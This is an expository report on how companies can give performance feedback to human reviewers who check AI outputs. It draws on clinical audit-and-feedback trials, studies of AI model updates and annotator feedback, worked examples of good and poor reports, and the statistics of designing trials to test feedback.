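If a company checks only the outputs its reviewers flag, the reviewers hear about their false alarms but never about their misses. Computer scientists call this apple tasting, because you find out whether an apple is good only by biting into it. *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (2022) explains that a learner in this position may be unable to observe its own errors. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists medical diagnosis and content moderation among the fields where the problem arises. According to *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020), algorithms that learn passively from such feedback do worse than they could. This research concerns software, but a reviewer who hears about only one kind of mistake has the same gap in her information.

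Suppose this feedback leads a reviewer in the running example to raise her criterion from 0.75 to 1.25, while her d′ stays at 2.0. The table compares a month before the change with a month after it:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs she flags | 26 | 10 |
| Flags that are right | 6 (23%) | 4 (40%) |
| Share of outputs she knows to be faulty | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Faults she misses and never hears about | 4 | 6 |

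The AI hasn't changed, but her catch rate has fallen from 60% to 40%. All she can see is that more of her flags are right and that the AI appears to make a third fewer mistakes. If she concludes that the AI has become more reliable, she may check even less carefully, and the next month's feedback will make it seem that she was right.

To break this cycle, the company has to reveal some answers for outputs that a reviewer passed. If experts reread a tenth of the team's work, they might find 16 misses a month. That is fewer than one for every two reviewers, so each reviewer would learn much more if the company showed all 16 to everyone. Seeded errors cost less, and with them each reviewer would see about six of her own misses a month, soon enough to remember what she had checked.

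### When the AI model changes

Feedback can teach a reviewer when to trust one model, but an update can make that knowledge wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, imagine a doctor whose AI predicts which patients will return to hospital. Over a year she learns that she can trust its predictions for elderly patients. The developer then replaces the model with one that is more accurate overall (98% instead of 95%) but makes its mistakes on elderly patients.

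The researchers tested this in a game where an AI judged whether objects were defective and workers decided whether to accept each verdict. Accepting a right verdict earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. Workers could also pay for the right answer, which left them with nothing for that object. The AI was right 80% of the time, so accepting every verdict would also earn nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn from feedback which objects the AI got wrong, such as blue squares.

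After 75 of the 150 objects, an update raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85% for some workers. These workers earned more if the update introduced no new kinds of error. If the AI made errors on objects it had previously judged correctly, they did worse than workers whose AI stayed at 80%, because they had to learn a new pattern of errors.

A company can check for this danger before an update by calculating a compatibility score:

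compatibility = outputs that both models get right ÷ outputs that the old model gets right

Suppose the old model gets 80 of 100 outputs right and the new one gets 85, but the new one gets ten of the old model's 80 wrong. The compatibility score, which is the share of the old model's correct outputs that the new model also gets right, is 70 ÷ 80, or 88%. Ten of the new model's 15 errors are in places where an experienced reviewer has learned to expect none. In one of Bansal and colleagues' tests, a model that predicted deaths in hospital performed better overall after retraining but got right only 40% of the cases it had got right before. Developers can reduce the problem by penalising new errors during training, and up to a point this loses little accuracy.

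The same thing could happen to the reviewers in the running example. Suppose the outputs each reviewer checks in a month contain ten faults, eight wrong figures and two bad citations. She has learned to concentrate on figures, so she catches 70% of the wrong figures but only 20% of the bad citations, which means she catches six faults and misses four. A new model then makes only eight faults a month, two in figures and six in citations. If she keeps checking the same way, she will miss more than five of the eight. Across the team, misses would rise from 160 to about 216 a month even though the model had improved.

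Reviewers may not notice the change by themselves. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, asked 252 people to match historical portraits using one of two face recognition models, and to say after each search whether the model had changed. They were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing, although the old model returned 378 possible matches on average and the new one 20. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting an AI after an update made it worse.

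Distrust can outlast its cause too. In an experiment in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), people bet on whether an AI's answers were right. After the AI had been confidently wrong several times, they bet less. They later got better again at judging which answers were right, but still bet less than before.

Human raters can change as well as the model. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that fact-checkers working without AI were right 75.1% of the time in one round of experiments and 82.7% in a later round, after more practice. In the later round, AI assistance brought no detectable benefit. A rater who had learned to rely on AI in the first round might have had little reason to do so by then.

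Announcing an update matters because old experience can outweigh new evidence. Biswas and colleagues compare people's estimates with those of an ideal learner, who combines an earlier belief with new answers as follows:

new belief = (S × old belief + number right) ÷ (S + number right + number wrong)

S is the number of observations the old belief is worth. Suppose a reviewer first expects 80% of outputs to be sound, with an S of 10, and then learns that 490 of 500 were sound. Her belief should rise to 97.6%. Then a new model replaces the old one, and only 90% of its outputs are sound. If nobody tells her, the next 100 answers should lower her belief only to 96.4%, because she is averaging the two models. If she knows about the update and resets S to 10, the same 100 answers bring her belief to 90.7%, close to the true rate.

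She can adjust even faster if the company collects known faults from the new model before the switch and lets her practise on them. The company should also record her results for the two models separately, because a combined catch rate isn't an accurate measure of how well she catches faults in either one.

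## Delivering performance reports and turning them into action

Case-by-case answers show a reviewer what a fault looks like. A performance report covers many cases, so it can also show her how often she misses faults and which kinds. The company has to decide who gives her the report, in what form, how often, and what help she gets to act on it.

Researchers have seldom compared these choices directly. *What do we know about how to do audit and feedback?* describes an early review of 85 trials that contained only five head-to-head comparisons of ways to deliver feedback. Most of the evidence again comes from comparisons across trials, which can't isolate the effect of one feature. The table shows Cochrane's current results alongside Ivers and colleagues' reanalysis of trials from its 2012 edition.

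| Choice | Trials up to June 2020 | Trials up to 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Messenger | Larger effects with a local champion the recipient knows | Larger effects with a supervisor or respected colleague |
| Format | Larger effects with interactive feedback | No significant difference between spoken and written |
| Frequency | Smaller effects when repeated | Larger effects the more often it came |
| Action plan | Larger effects with a plan, no clear effect from writing it jointly | Largest effects with both a plan and a goal |
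| Facilitation | Larger effects | Not tested |

### Messenger and format

In the older trials, the estimated gain was 25 points when a supervisor or respected colleague gave the feedback, 15 when researchers did, and 9 when an employer or standards body did. These estimates come from a statistical model and are far above the trials' median gain of 4.4 points, so only the differences between them are informative. Those differences are also uncertain, because only ten of the 98 comparisons involved a supervisor or colleague and only three involved an employer or standards body.

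A colleague who does the same work can vouch for the data and offer practical advice. For the reviewers in the running example, this suggests having an experienced reviewer deliver the report rather than a quality department. If the person delivering it sets a reviewer's pay, she might spend the meeting defending her score. However, the older trials put supervisors and respected colleagues in one category, so they can't show whether supervisors do as well as peers.

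Cochrane found that interactive feedback had larger effects than written feedback or lectures alone. The 2012 edition had favoured combining speech and writing, but the reanalysis, which added trials at high risk of bias, found no significant difference. The advantage of interactive feedback may come more from the chance to reply than from speech itself. In a conversation, recipients can ask about a figure they doubt instead of having to accept or dismiss it, as they would with a written report.

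### Why repeated feedback now looks worse

The 2012 edition favoured giving feedback more than once, and the current edition links repetition with smaller effects. Ivers and colleagues estimated these gains, in percentage points, with the number of comparisons in brackets:

| How often clinicians received feedback | Trials up to 2002 | Trials up to 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to weekly | 28.6 (2) | 27.6 (5) |
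| Up to monthly | 18.3 (4) | 18.5 (10) |
| Less than monthly | 1.1 (10) | 14.0 (26) |
| Once | 10.0 (30) | 7.5 (52) |

Cochrane now records only whether feedback was repeated, which puts weekly and yearly reports in the same category, but this doesn't explain the reversal. Averaging the three repeated categories in the trials up to 2010, weighted by number of comparisons, still gives about 17 points for repeated feedback and 7.5 for a single report. But the same calculation for the trials up to 2002 gives about 9 points for repeated feedback and 10 for a single report. The apparent benefit of repetition has therefore changed before as new trials came in, and may never have been secure.

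Timing could explain part of the reversal. Researchers who send one report may measure its effect within months, while those who send reports for two years may measure at the end, when the effect has faded. In the Ontario letter trial, much of the effect had faded within a year. Researchers may also choose long programmes for harder problems, such as chronic disease care, and the current analysis doesn't adjust for that.

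Fatigue is a less complete explanation. If people stop reading after the first report, later reports will add little, but they shouldn't make the programme less effective than sending only one. To settle this, researchers would have to randomly assign people to receive one report or several with the same content, and measure everyone at the same times.

A company has to repeat its audit to find out whether anything has changed, but it can avoid sending scores that contain little new information. Suppose a reviewer sees 15 seeded errors a month and her true catch rate stays at 60%. Her score will still move by 20 points or more from one month to the next about a third of the time, by chance alone, and she may draw lessons from changes that mean nothing.

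Waiting longer makes the score more reliable but also older. Khan, Alderson and colleagues (2020), in *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods*, checked 57 reports from British national audits and found only three with data less than six months old. They warn that recipients may dismiss old results. The problem would be worse for people who review AI outputs, because their company may have replaced the model in the meantime. A reasonable compromise is to send each reviewer a monthly list of the errors she missed, without a score, and her catch rate every six months.

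### The Feedback GAP trial

Psychologists have found that action plans work better in an "if–then" form. For instance, a doctor might decide, "If a patient with diabetes comes in for any reason, then I will measure their blood pressure." *Feedback GAP* tested whether a worksheet for writing such plans would make feedback more effective.

The trial began with 53 family doctors in 14 Ontario clinics, who cared for 4,617 patients with diabetes, heart disease or both. Every six months for two years, each doctor received a report by courier. It showed what share of the doctor's patients met each quality target, beside the share achieved by the best 10% of participating doctors. It also came with a page of suggestions. In half the clinics, the researchers added a one-page worksheet for setting goals and writing if–then plans. Doctors in both groups could earn education credits by returning a form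 about their results.

After two years, the groups had these results:

| Measure | Report and worksheet | Report only |
|---|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure | 128 | 128 |
| LDL cholesterol (mmol/l) | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Score for recommended tests and prescriptions (out of 100) | 72 | 70 |
| HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar | 7.2% | 7.4% |
| Patients with a recent blood pressure test | 81% | 69% |

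The first three were the main outcomes, and none differed significantly between the groups. Blood pressure testing already differed at the start, at 85% against 74%, and fell in both groups, so the large gap is weak evidence of an effect. The difference in blood sugar is stronger evidence, though it was one of many secondary outcomes.

Only 10 of the 22 doctors who received the worksheet ever completed it, and five of those did so only once. Half of the goals they wrote described a result, such as more patients with normal blood pressure, rather than something the doctor would do. Even among the 10 who completed it, the main outcomes were not significantly better.

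The researchers think that sending the worksheet with little support was part of the problem. In interviews, doctors also described obstacles that a written plan couldn't remove. Many clinics had nobody responsible for searching records for patients overdue for a check. Some doctors thought the targets were too aggressive. They also had reason to doubt the data, because the reports could leave out tests that specialists had ordered. Partway through the trial, the form for education credits began asking doctors in both groups to decide on a change to their practice, which may have narrowed the difference between the groups. With only 14 clinics, the trial could also easily have missed a small effect.

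*Feedback GAP* is therefore better evidence against mailing people a worksheet than against action plans. It fits reasonably well with Cochrane's results, which favour giving recipients specific advice and show no clear benefit from involving them in writing the plan. The evidence for combining a plan with a goal is weaker than the older reanalysis suggests, because it comes from four comparisons. In the same analysis, feedback with a goal but no plan had a smaller estimated effect (11 points) than feedback with neither (18 points), though only five comparisons had a goal alone. A company that sets a target for its reviewers should at least tell them how they might reach it.

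### How groups move from doubt to a plan

Facilitation means helping people use feedback, such as by working out why performance is poor and choosing what to change. Trials have given this name to at least 26 kinds of help, lasting from 15 minutes to 30 hours in total, so the larger average effect of feedback with facilitation doesn't show which kind works.

*Audit and group feedback in nursing home physician groups* uses recordings of 15 meetings in Dutch nursing homes to describe how 163 doctors and other staff discussed audits of their antibiotic prescribing for chest infections. Each meeting was scheduled for an hour, or an hour and a half for the three groups that also discussed a second audit. Usually, a doctor who taught at the researchers' university led the discussion and a researcher explained the charts.

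The meetings tended to follow a pattern that Canadian researchers had described earlier. People reacted to a result, questioned its accuracy, and attributed it to circumstances. Some then talked about their own practice. They began to discuss change when someone said that a gap mattered or that something could be different. If others responded to that remark, the group might agree on a plan.

In one meeting, the group's doubt about the data was useful because someone could check the record and find a cause. The group couldn't believe that anyone had prescribed amoxicillin, which their guideline didn't recommend, and suspected a recording error. Someone suggested that a trainee family doctor might have prescribed it, and the researcher later confirmed this. The group decided to explain the nursing home guideline to new trainees, hang its flowcharts at their desks, and monitor for six months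 how often staff used a blood test that helps show whether an infection needs antibiotics.

Nine of the 15 groups agreed on specific actions. Small groups talked more, but they were no more likely to make plans. The groups that agreed on actions averaged about 12 people, and the others about ten. Groups were more likely to agree on an action when the person responsible for the problem was in the room. In one case, a doctor who was drafting next year's budget offered to add a second testing device to it. One of the smallest meetings produced no plan after an emergency called people away, leaving two junior doctors and a manager without medical training.

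Facilitators sometimes stopped a useful discussion by keeping to the agenda. When one participant said she never used the blood test, the facilitator replied that those results would come later, and nobody returned to her remark. In two of the meetings that produced no plan, the facilitator felt short of time and suggested solutions instead of drawing them out of the group. Groups seldom adopted a facilitator's suggestion at once, though a suggestion sometimes gave them another idea.

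Many of the plans were about equipment, new staff or recording data rather than the doctors' own prescribing, and several groups put off harder changes until another meeting. The researchers didn't check whether anyone carried out the plans, so the recordings are evidence about how people reach a plan but not about whether it improves care.

Companies should prepare for reviewers to doubt their audit results. Whoever presents the results should bring the outputs in which the reviewer missed errors, along with their sources, and be able to correct mistakes in the audit. If many reviewers miss errors because a source is hard to open, someone who can fix the problem should attend the meeting.

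### Annotators with and without direct contact

Many people who rate or correct AI outputs work for a contractor and never speak to the company that uses their work. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) compared this arrangement with direct contact between annotators and the company, over about a year at IBM. The annotators questioned an AI system that answered from a set of documents, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). They checked the documents and corrected the answers, and IBM used the conversations to test AI models.

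Seven annotators worked for IBM and could reach the researchers by message or video call. Another 40 worked for an outside firm. Their questions and the researchers' replies went through a representative of that firm, who met the researchers weekly and decided how to pass on the feedback.

After a pilot, the researchers told both groups that their questions were too easy, because the AI's answers rarely needed correcting. They also improved the instructions and added prompts to the software.

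| | Direct contact | Through a representative |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | By the hour | Per accepted conversation |
| Usual time per conversation | 45 minutes or more | Under 45 minutes |
| AI answers corrected in the pilot | 41% | 28% |
| AI answers corrected afterwards | 92% | 71% |
| Conversations accepted on review | 87% | 69% |

The difference in acceptance rates understates the gap in quality because the outside firm had rejected 309 of its annotators' 800 conversations before IBM's review. If the conversations IBM reviewed were typical of those the firm had accepted, about 42% of the original 800 would have passed both checks.

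But direct contact may not have caused the gap. People paid by the hour have more reason to read carefully than people paid per conversation. The IBM annotators were also more experienced, and they did the reviewing, so they may have favoured work like their own. Acceptance is also a doubtful measure of quality, because the reviewers accepted 72% of the conversations that a language model had written. The outside annotators improved almost as much after the pilot, by 43 percentage points compared with 51 for the IBM annotators, so feedback through a representative may work better than the final gap suggests. Every group received feedback, so the study can't separate the effect of feedback from the effects of practice and better software.

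The survey suggests that direct contact may have prevented misunderstandings about the order of steps in the task. All seven IBM annotators described the steps in the right order, but three of the ten outside annotators who had written more than 100 conversations each did not. Those three still misunderstood the task after all that practice, and they had no direct way to ask about it. Rosenthal and colleagues used questions from the IBM group to improve the instructions for everyone. Any company that relies on a contractor could do the same by keeping a few raters in direct contact.

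### What overseers want to hear back

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they oversaw an AI learning assistant that helped 159 statistics students with exercises. Each tutor read at least five of the assistant's conversations a week and commented on how it should have behaved.

By the sixth week, the tutors found the work repetitive and doubted it had any effect. One said they "don't know whether it helps". The tutors were also unsure what standard to apply, and one said commenting felt "like giving an opinion".

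In week nine, the researchers changed the interface so that tutors could choose which conversations to read, share interesting ones with each other, message students, and receive comments on their own feedback in an inbox. They also used the tutors' earlier comments to revise the assistant's instructions, so that it gave shorter explanations and hints that revealed less of the answer.

Afterwards, seven of the eight tutors rated their sense of mastery higher, and the eighth's rating did not change. One valued the comments in the inbox but wanted them sooner and more often. Several liked sharing conversations, which some had already been doing through private channels. But the tutors still couldn't tell whether most of their comments made a difference, and they lacked a shared standard. One tutor had noticed that they treated something as a problem in one conversation and took the opposite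 view in another.

The study measured how the tutors felt about the work, but not how accurately they judged the assistant. It had no control group, and the tutors used the new features for only about three weeks. It still identifies the problem that an overseer may never learn what happened to her flag. Clinical feedback rarely has to cover this, because a doctor knows that her prescription reaches the patient. A performance report could tell the overseer, for example, that engineers fixed a fault she had reported.

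Faas and colleagues argue that no interface could have solved the tutors' other problem, because someone first had to decide how the assistant should behave. A performance report also depends on a prior decision. If a company hasn't decided what counts as a fault, a score will only show how closely an overseer agrees with whoever marked her work.

### Automated feedback to conference reviewers

Software can comment on far more work than a colleague has time to discuss. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a large randomised test of software that gave specific suggestions to reviewers at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference. The reviewers were assessing scientific papers rather than AI outputs. The software commented on one review at a time rather than on performance over a period, so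 this was not audit and feedback in the usual sense.

The researchers randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews to receive feedback. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, a system built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked it for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. The system usually commented on three or four passages and suggested how to improve them. Before the reviewer saw the comments, other software checked that they were constructive and did more than restate the review. Only the reviewer and the conference's programme chairs could see the comments, and the reviewer could ignore them.

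Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. This comparison slightly overstates the effect of feedback because it excludes 3,521 selected reviews that received none, mostly because the system found nothing to improve. Even if none of those reviews were revised, the revision rate across all selected reviews would be 22.4%, still 13 points above the control group.

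Reviews selected for feedback grew by 14 words more than the others on average, and those that reviewers revised after feedback grew by 80 words. Researchers who didn't know which version was which judged the revised reviews clearer and more informative than the originals. These results don't show that the reviewers' criticisms became more accurate. Nearly three-quarters of the people who received suggestions made no substantive changes, even though the suggestions were specific, arrived quickly and took little effort to follow.

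A company could use similar software to ask a reviewer which sentence she meant when she rejected an output as "unclear". Using a model to tell her whether an output contained a fault would be riskier. If the model resembles the one that wrote the output, it may miss the same errors, and she may learn to miss them too.

### Reminders and training

Cochrane concludes that reminders and training can add to the effect of feedback. Training helps people who don't know what to do, while a reminder helps those who know but forget, because it appears when they are about to act. A reviewer who never thinks to test whether a total includes refunds needs training first, and then perhaps a reminder to run the test.

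Reminders can also replace advice from a colleague who isn't available. Rosenthal and colleagues intended the prompts in their software to do this, showing them when, for example, a conversation drew on too few documents. But the outside annotators, who had nobody to ask directly, valued the prompts less than the IBM annotators did. On average, they rated the loss of quality if the prompts disappeared at 2.9 out of 5, while the IBM annotators rated it at 4.3. People may need to understand why a reminder matters before they find it useful. A company should show reminders only where they apply, since a reviewer who sees the same one on all 500 outputs will probably stop reading it.

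### A poor report and a good one

Both of these invented reports describe the same reviewer over the same six months. The company's quality department emails the first one in mid-October:

> Your accuracy from January to June was 95.3%. The team average was 95.3%, and you rank 21st of 40. Reviewers should pay closer attention to detail. Please read the attached guidelines (46 pages), complete the goal-setting worksheet and return it to this address.

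Maria, an experienced reviewer on the same team, sends the second on 3 July:

> From January to June you caught 36 of 60 planted figures that didn't match their source. That is 60%, give or take 12 points for luck. Our best reviewers catch about 75%, which is your target for December. You wrongly flagged 4% of sound outputs, which is within the 5% limit. You caught 21 of the 23 figures copied from the wrong row, which is excellent, but only 5 of the 20 totals that left out a refund or discount. I have attached all 24 errors you missed, with their sources. I suggest that when an output contains a total, you add up the items in the source before you approve it. Your quota is now 20 outputs a month lower to give you time for this. Could we go through three of the totals on Thursday? I'd also like to know if you think we marked any of them wrongly, or if a different plan would suit you better.

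| Poor report | Good report | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Comes from a department she doesn't know | Comes from a colleague who does the same job | Feedback had larger effects with a known local champion |
| Offers no conversation | Proposes a meeting about real cases | She can challenge the data and ask what to do |
| Gives accuracy and a rank | Gives catches and false alarms, with a margin for luck | Accuracy hides missed faults, and ranks are mostly luck |
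| Compares her with the average | Compares her with the best reviewers | She is already average, so she has no reason to change |
| Arrives more than three months late | Arrives within days | By October she may be reviewing a different model's work |
| Mentions nothing she does well | Names a kind of error she catches reliably | She knows which habits to keep |
| Asks for "closer attention to detail" | Gives one action and says when to take it | She can start with the next output |
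| Leaves her to write a plan alone | Suggests a plan she can change | Most doctors in *Feedback GAP* never completed the worksheet |
| Adds work | Makes time for the new check | Feedback can't fix a lack of time |

The evidence is stronger for some of these differences than for others. Comparisons across trials support having someone the recipient knows deliver the report, discussing it with the recipient, and making a specific plan. Khan and colleagues included praise in their checklist, which they based on evidence, theory and expert opinion, but the reason given here for using praise is only common sense.

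The plan could also meet the target. If the new check raised her catches from 5 to 15 of the 20 faulty totals and nothing else changed, she would catch 46 of the 60 planted errors, or 77%. She and Maria could not make that calculation if the plan were only "closer attention to detail."

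## Testing whether the feedback works and does no harm

If the reviewer's catch rate rises after Maria's report, she and the reviewer will probably credit the report. The same reasoning would have misled Witt, Prakash-Asrani and colleagues (2026). Their study, *Association Between Peer Comparison Feedback and Hospitalist Antibiotic Prescribing*, included 169 doctors at five hospitals around Atlanta. After one teaching session, each doctor received an email every two months comparing their use of certain broad-spectrum antibiotics with their peers' use, adjusted for how ill their patients were.

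The main analysis covered 145 doctors at four of the five hospitals, leaving out the fifth because it joined late. The doctors prescribed 8% less after the emails began than before (rate ratio 0.92, 95% confidence interval 0.87 to 0.96). Once the researchers accounted for existing trends and the mix of patients, the reduction was 3% and could easily have been due to chance (0.97, 0.91 to 1.04).

### Why before-and-after figures mislead

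Prescribing was already falling by about 1% in each two-month period. The study had 12 periods, and at each hospital the periods after the emails began were on average six periods later than the periods before. Prescribing would therefore have fallen by about 6% between the two even if nobody had sent an email. Witt and colleagues write that a simple before-and-after analysis would have led them to report a significant effect.

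The researchers could separate the effect of the emails from the trend because the hospitals started at different times (a stepped-wedge design). For several months, some hospitals received emails while others waited to start. The hospitals started in random order, according to a conference abstract, *Impact of peer-comparison feedback on hospitalists' antibiotic prescribing of broad-spectrum antibiotics* (Fridkin, Witt and colleagues, 2026). But random order can't do much to balance the differences between so few hospitals.

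The emails may still have had an effect. The confidence interval includes a 9% reduction, which is larger than the 5% the Ontario letters achieved. The doctors all belonged to one department, so those still waiting for the emails may have heard about them from colleagues. Poor readership is a less likely explanation, because the result was similar among the 76 doctors who confirmed they had received and understood their reports.

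Organisations that run audits often change their feedback and then watch for improvement. *Embedded trials within national clinical audit programmes* points out that the results are hard to interpret, because any one change is likely to have a small effect and other things also affect performance. Even more things can affect performance at a company that oversees AI, which may improve its reviewers' software or replace the model while the reviewers get better with practice. If the company gives feedback only to its worst performers, regression to the mean will add to the apparent gain.

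A control group solves most of these problems. The company could give reports to 20 of its 40 reviewers now and to the other 20 six months later, so that everyone gets the feedback. A stepped-wedge design, in which groups start getting reports at different times, would also give everyone the feedback. But a model update halfway through would reach groups at different stages, and the analysis would have to separate the effect of the update from the effect of the feedback.

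### Assigning individuals or whole teams

A reviewer who learns from feedback to check a total by adding up its items may mention it to a colleague in the control group. Researchers call this contamination, and it makes feedback look less effective than it is. Many avoid it by running a cluster trial, which assigns whole clinics to receive feedback or not.

Whether a trial assigns clusters or individual clinicians may matter a great deal. *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care*, the 2025 review of ways to reduce low-value care, pooled 20 trials that combined feedback with education for clinicians. The combination reduced low-value care (odds ratio 0.73). In cluster trials the odds ratio was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 0.73), but in trials that assigned individual clinicians it was 1.00 (0.87 to 1.15), which means no effect.

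Contamination can hardly explain the whole difference. It could have turned an odds ratio of 0.65 into 1.00 only if clinicians in the control groups had improved as much as those who received the feedback. Even for an odds ratio of 0.87, the favourable end of the interval, they would have had to gain about two-thirds of the benefit from their colleagues.

Bias in the cluster trials could also explain the difference. A trial with few clinics can easily start with unequal groups, and staff who know which group their clinic is in may choose patients differently. Only 26 of all 140 trials in the review had a low risk of bias on every criterion. The two kinds of trial may also have tested different things. Meetings are easier to hold for a whole clinic than for scattered individuals, and more intensive programmes had larger effects (0.59, against 0.82 for less intensive ones). The reviewers give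 the difference between cluster and individual trials low credibility, and the Ontario trial, which assigned doctors individually, did find an effect.

Whether a company should assign overseers to trial groups individually or by team depends on how much they talk to each other. Raters who work alone at home can be assigned individually with little risk. Reviewers who share an office should probably be assigned by team or shift, provided there are several teams in each group. With only two teams, the trial couldn't separate the effect of feedback from other differences between them. But if contamination gives the control group a third of a six-point gain, the difference between groups falls to four points, and the trial needs more than twice as many people to detect it.

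### How many overseers a trial needs

Suppose a company wants to detect a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 66%, close to the average gain in clinical trials. It wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the gain is real. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, each group needs this many seeded errors:

errors per group = 7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

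p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates, and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and threshold. The answer is 7.85 × (0.240 + 0.224) ÷ 0.0036, or about 1,010.

This would be enough if every error went to a different person. In practice each overseer sees many errors, and her results resemble one another because she is good or bad at the job. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance on a scale from 0 to 1. If each person sees m errors, the company has to multiply the sample by the design effect:

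design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 50 errors per overseer and a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 3.45, so each group needs about 3,490 errors, or 70 overseers. The 0.05 is a guess, because nobody has published ρ for people who oversee AI. It implies that overseers' true catch rates have a standard deviation of about 11 points, close to the 10 assumed for the running example. Witt and colleagues estimated a ρ of 0.04 for prescribing.

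The 40 reviewers in the running example are too few. In two groups of 20, with 50 seeded errors each, they could reliably detect only a gain of about 11 points. Planting more errors hardly helps, because the shortage is of people:

| Design with 40 reviewers | Smallest gain it can detect (points) |
|---|---|
| Two groups, 50 errors each | 11 |
| Two groups, 90 errors each | 10 |
| Two groups, unlimited errors | 9 |
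| Two groups, 50 errors each, adjusted for 50 earlier ones | 8 |
| Crossover, 50 errors in each period | 4 |

Baseline adjustment is the easiest improvement. The company scores every reviewer before the trial and adjusts the results for those scores, so that a reviewer who was always good doesn't count as a success for the feedback. If r is the correlation between reviewers' scores before and after, the trial needs only 1 − r² times as many reviewers. With 50 errors at each stage, r would be about 0.72 if the reviewers' underlying skill were stable, so detecting a six-point gain would take 33 reviewers per group instead of 70.

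In a crossover design, each person works under one arrangement and then the other, with half the team starting on each. Comparing people with themselves keeps the differences between them from distorting the result. But the design works only if the first arrangement's effect disappears before the second begins. It could suit a test of reminders, which the company can switch off, but not a test of training, because reviewers would still know what they had learned, such as how to check a total.

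A company could instead give half the team feedback on figures and the other half feedback on citations. Each half serves as the control group for the other half's topic. Both halves receive feedback and know that someone is measuring them, so neither fact can explain a difference between the halves.

### What a small monitoring team can do

Monitors work in small teams and see few real problems, so a trial would have to use their practice sessions. Suppose five monitors each do one session a month that includes ten faulty transcripts, and they receive performance reports for six months and none for another six. After a year, the team could reliably detect a difference in the share of faulty transcripts caught only if it was roughly 15 percentage points or more.

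Ten companies running the same trial with five monitors each could detect a difference of three to four points, if the reports worked equally well everywhere. They would have to agree on the kinds of fault, the length of the sessions and what counts as a catch, but they wouldn't need to share transcripts, because each company could report only how many faults each monitor was shown and how many they caught. Nobody appears to have organised such a trial. Until someone does, a small team can keep careful records and look for large changes, but it shouldn't conclude from a year of its own data that feedback failed.

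### Comparing versions of feedback

Clinical researchers have long complained that too many trials compare feedback with no feedback. Later trials also made little use of earlier findings. Of the 32 trials published after 2002 in the cumulative analysis by Ivers and colleagues, only six had a supervisor or respected colleague give the feedback, and none combined an explicit goal with an action plan. *Reinvigorating stagnant science* (Grimshaw, Ivers and colleagues, 2019) calls most further trials of this kind research waste.

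They propose implementation laboratories instead. An organisation that already sends feedback to many professionals works with researchers to test its current version against a new one, B. If B does better, it becomes the standard. The organisation then tests B against C, drops C if it is less effective or costs more, and moves on to D. The extra cost is modest because the organisation already collects the data and sends the reports. In their earlier paper on theory, Ivers and colleagues say managers may like such trials because everyone receives some form of feedback.

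In a Scottish trial described by Grimshaw and colleagues, researchers assigned all 795 dental practices to receive feedback on their antibiotic prescribing or not, with four receiving it for every one that did not. Among those that received it, they also varied whether the report said what to do, whether it included a regional comparator, and whether it came two or three times in a year. Each practice therefore helped to answer several questions. Feedback reduced antibiotic prescriptions by 6%. Advice and a comparator reduced them further, but a third report brought no extra benefit.

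Comparing two good versions of feedback takes a larger trial than comparing either with no feedback, because the difference in their effects will be smaller. If one version raised reviewers' catch rate to 64% and another raised it to 66%, a trial would need about 620 reviewers in each group to tell them apart, on the same assumptions as before. Very few companies employ that many reviewers, but those that hire raters by the thousand could run such trials cheaply. The large test of automated feedback to conference reviewers worked in much the same way.

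Grimshaw and colleagues suggest that both sides of an implementation laboratory commit for at least three years, and warn that the arrangement is difficult if the organisation needs a positive result. They want several laboratories to coordinate, because one laboratory can't show whether a finding holds elsewhere. *What is the role of randomised trials in implementation science?* recommends borrowing from cancer research the master protocol, in which one overall design serves many successive tests. Implementation laboratories are still fairly new in practice, and *Using Social Network Analysis to Inform Implementation Science Infrastructure Development* notes that teams have little published guidance on how to build one.

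The first few trials on AI overseers should still include a group without feedback, as the Scottish trial did for dentists. That group can be small, but a four-to-one split needs about 56% more people in total than an even split.

### When feedback lowers performance

A group without feedback also makes it possible to see whether feedback does harm. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, a 1996 meta-analysis by the management researchers Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi, pooled 607 comparisons between people who received feedback on a task and people who did not. It covers many kinds of work and study, not just health care. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but made it worse in more than a third of the comparisons.

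Chance alone can't explain so many failures. The comparisons averaged about 39 observations each. If feedback always had the average effect and every comparison were that size, only about one in ten would have come out negative.

In *Feedback Interventions* (1998), Kluger and DeNisi propose feedback intervention theory, which explains the effects of feedback by how it shifts attention. People can attend to only a few gaps between their performance and their goals at a time, and feedback changes which ones they attend to. It can direct attention to the details of the task, the task as a whole, or the self. A reviewer who reads that she ranks 35th of 40 may start to think about her reputation or her job. Those thoughts take mental capacity she needs for checking, and they may upset her.

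The theory predicts more harm on difficult tasks, where people have less capacity to spare. In the meta-analysis, feedback did help more when a task was simple or familiar. Kluger and DeNisi note that the people who most need feedback therefore tend to benefit least from it. This is a problem for oversight, because a new reviewer looking for subtle faults needs feedback but has a difficult, unfamiliar task.

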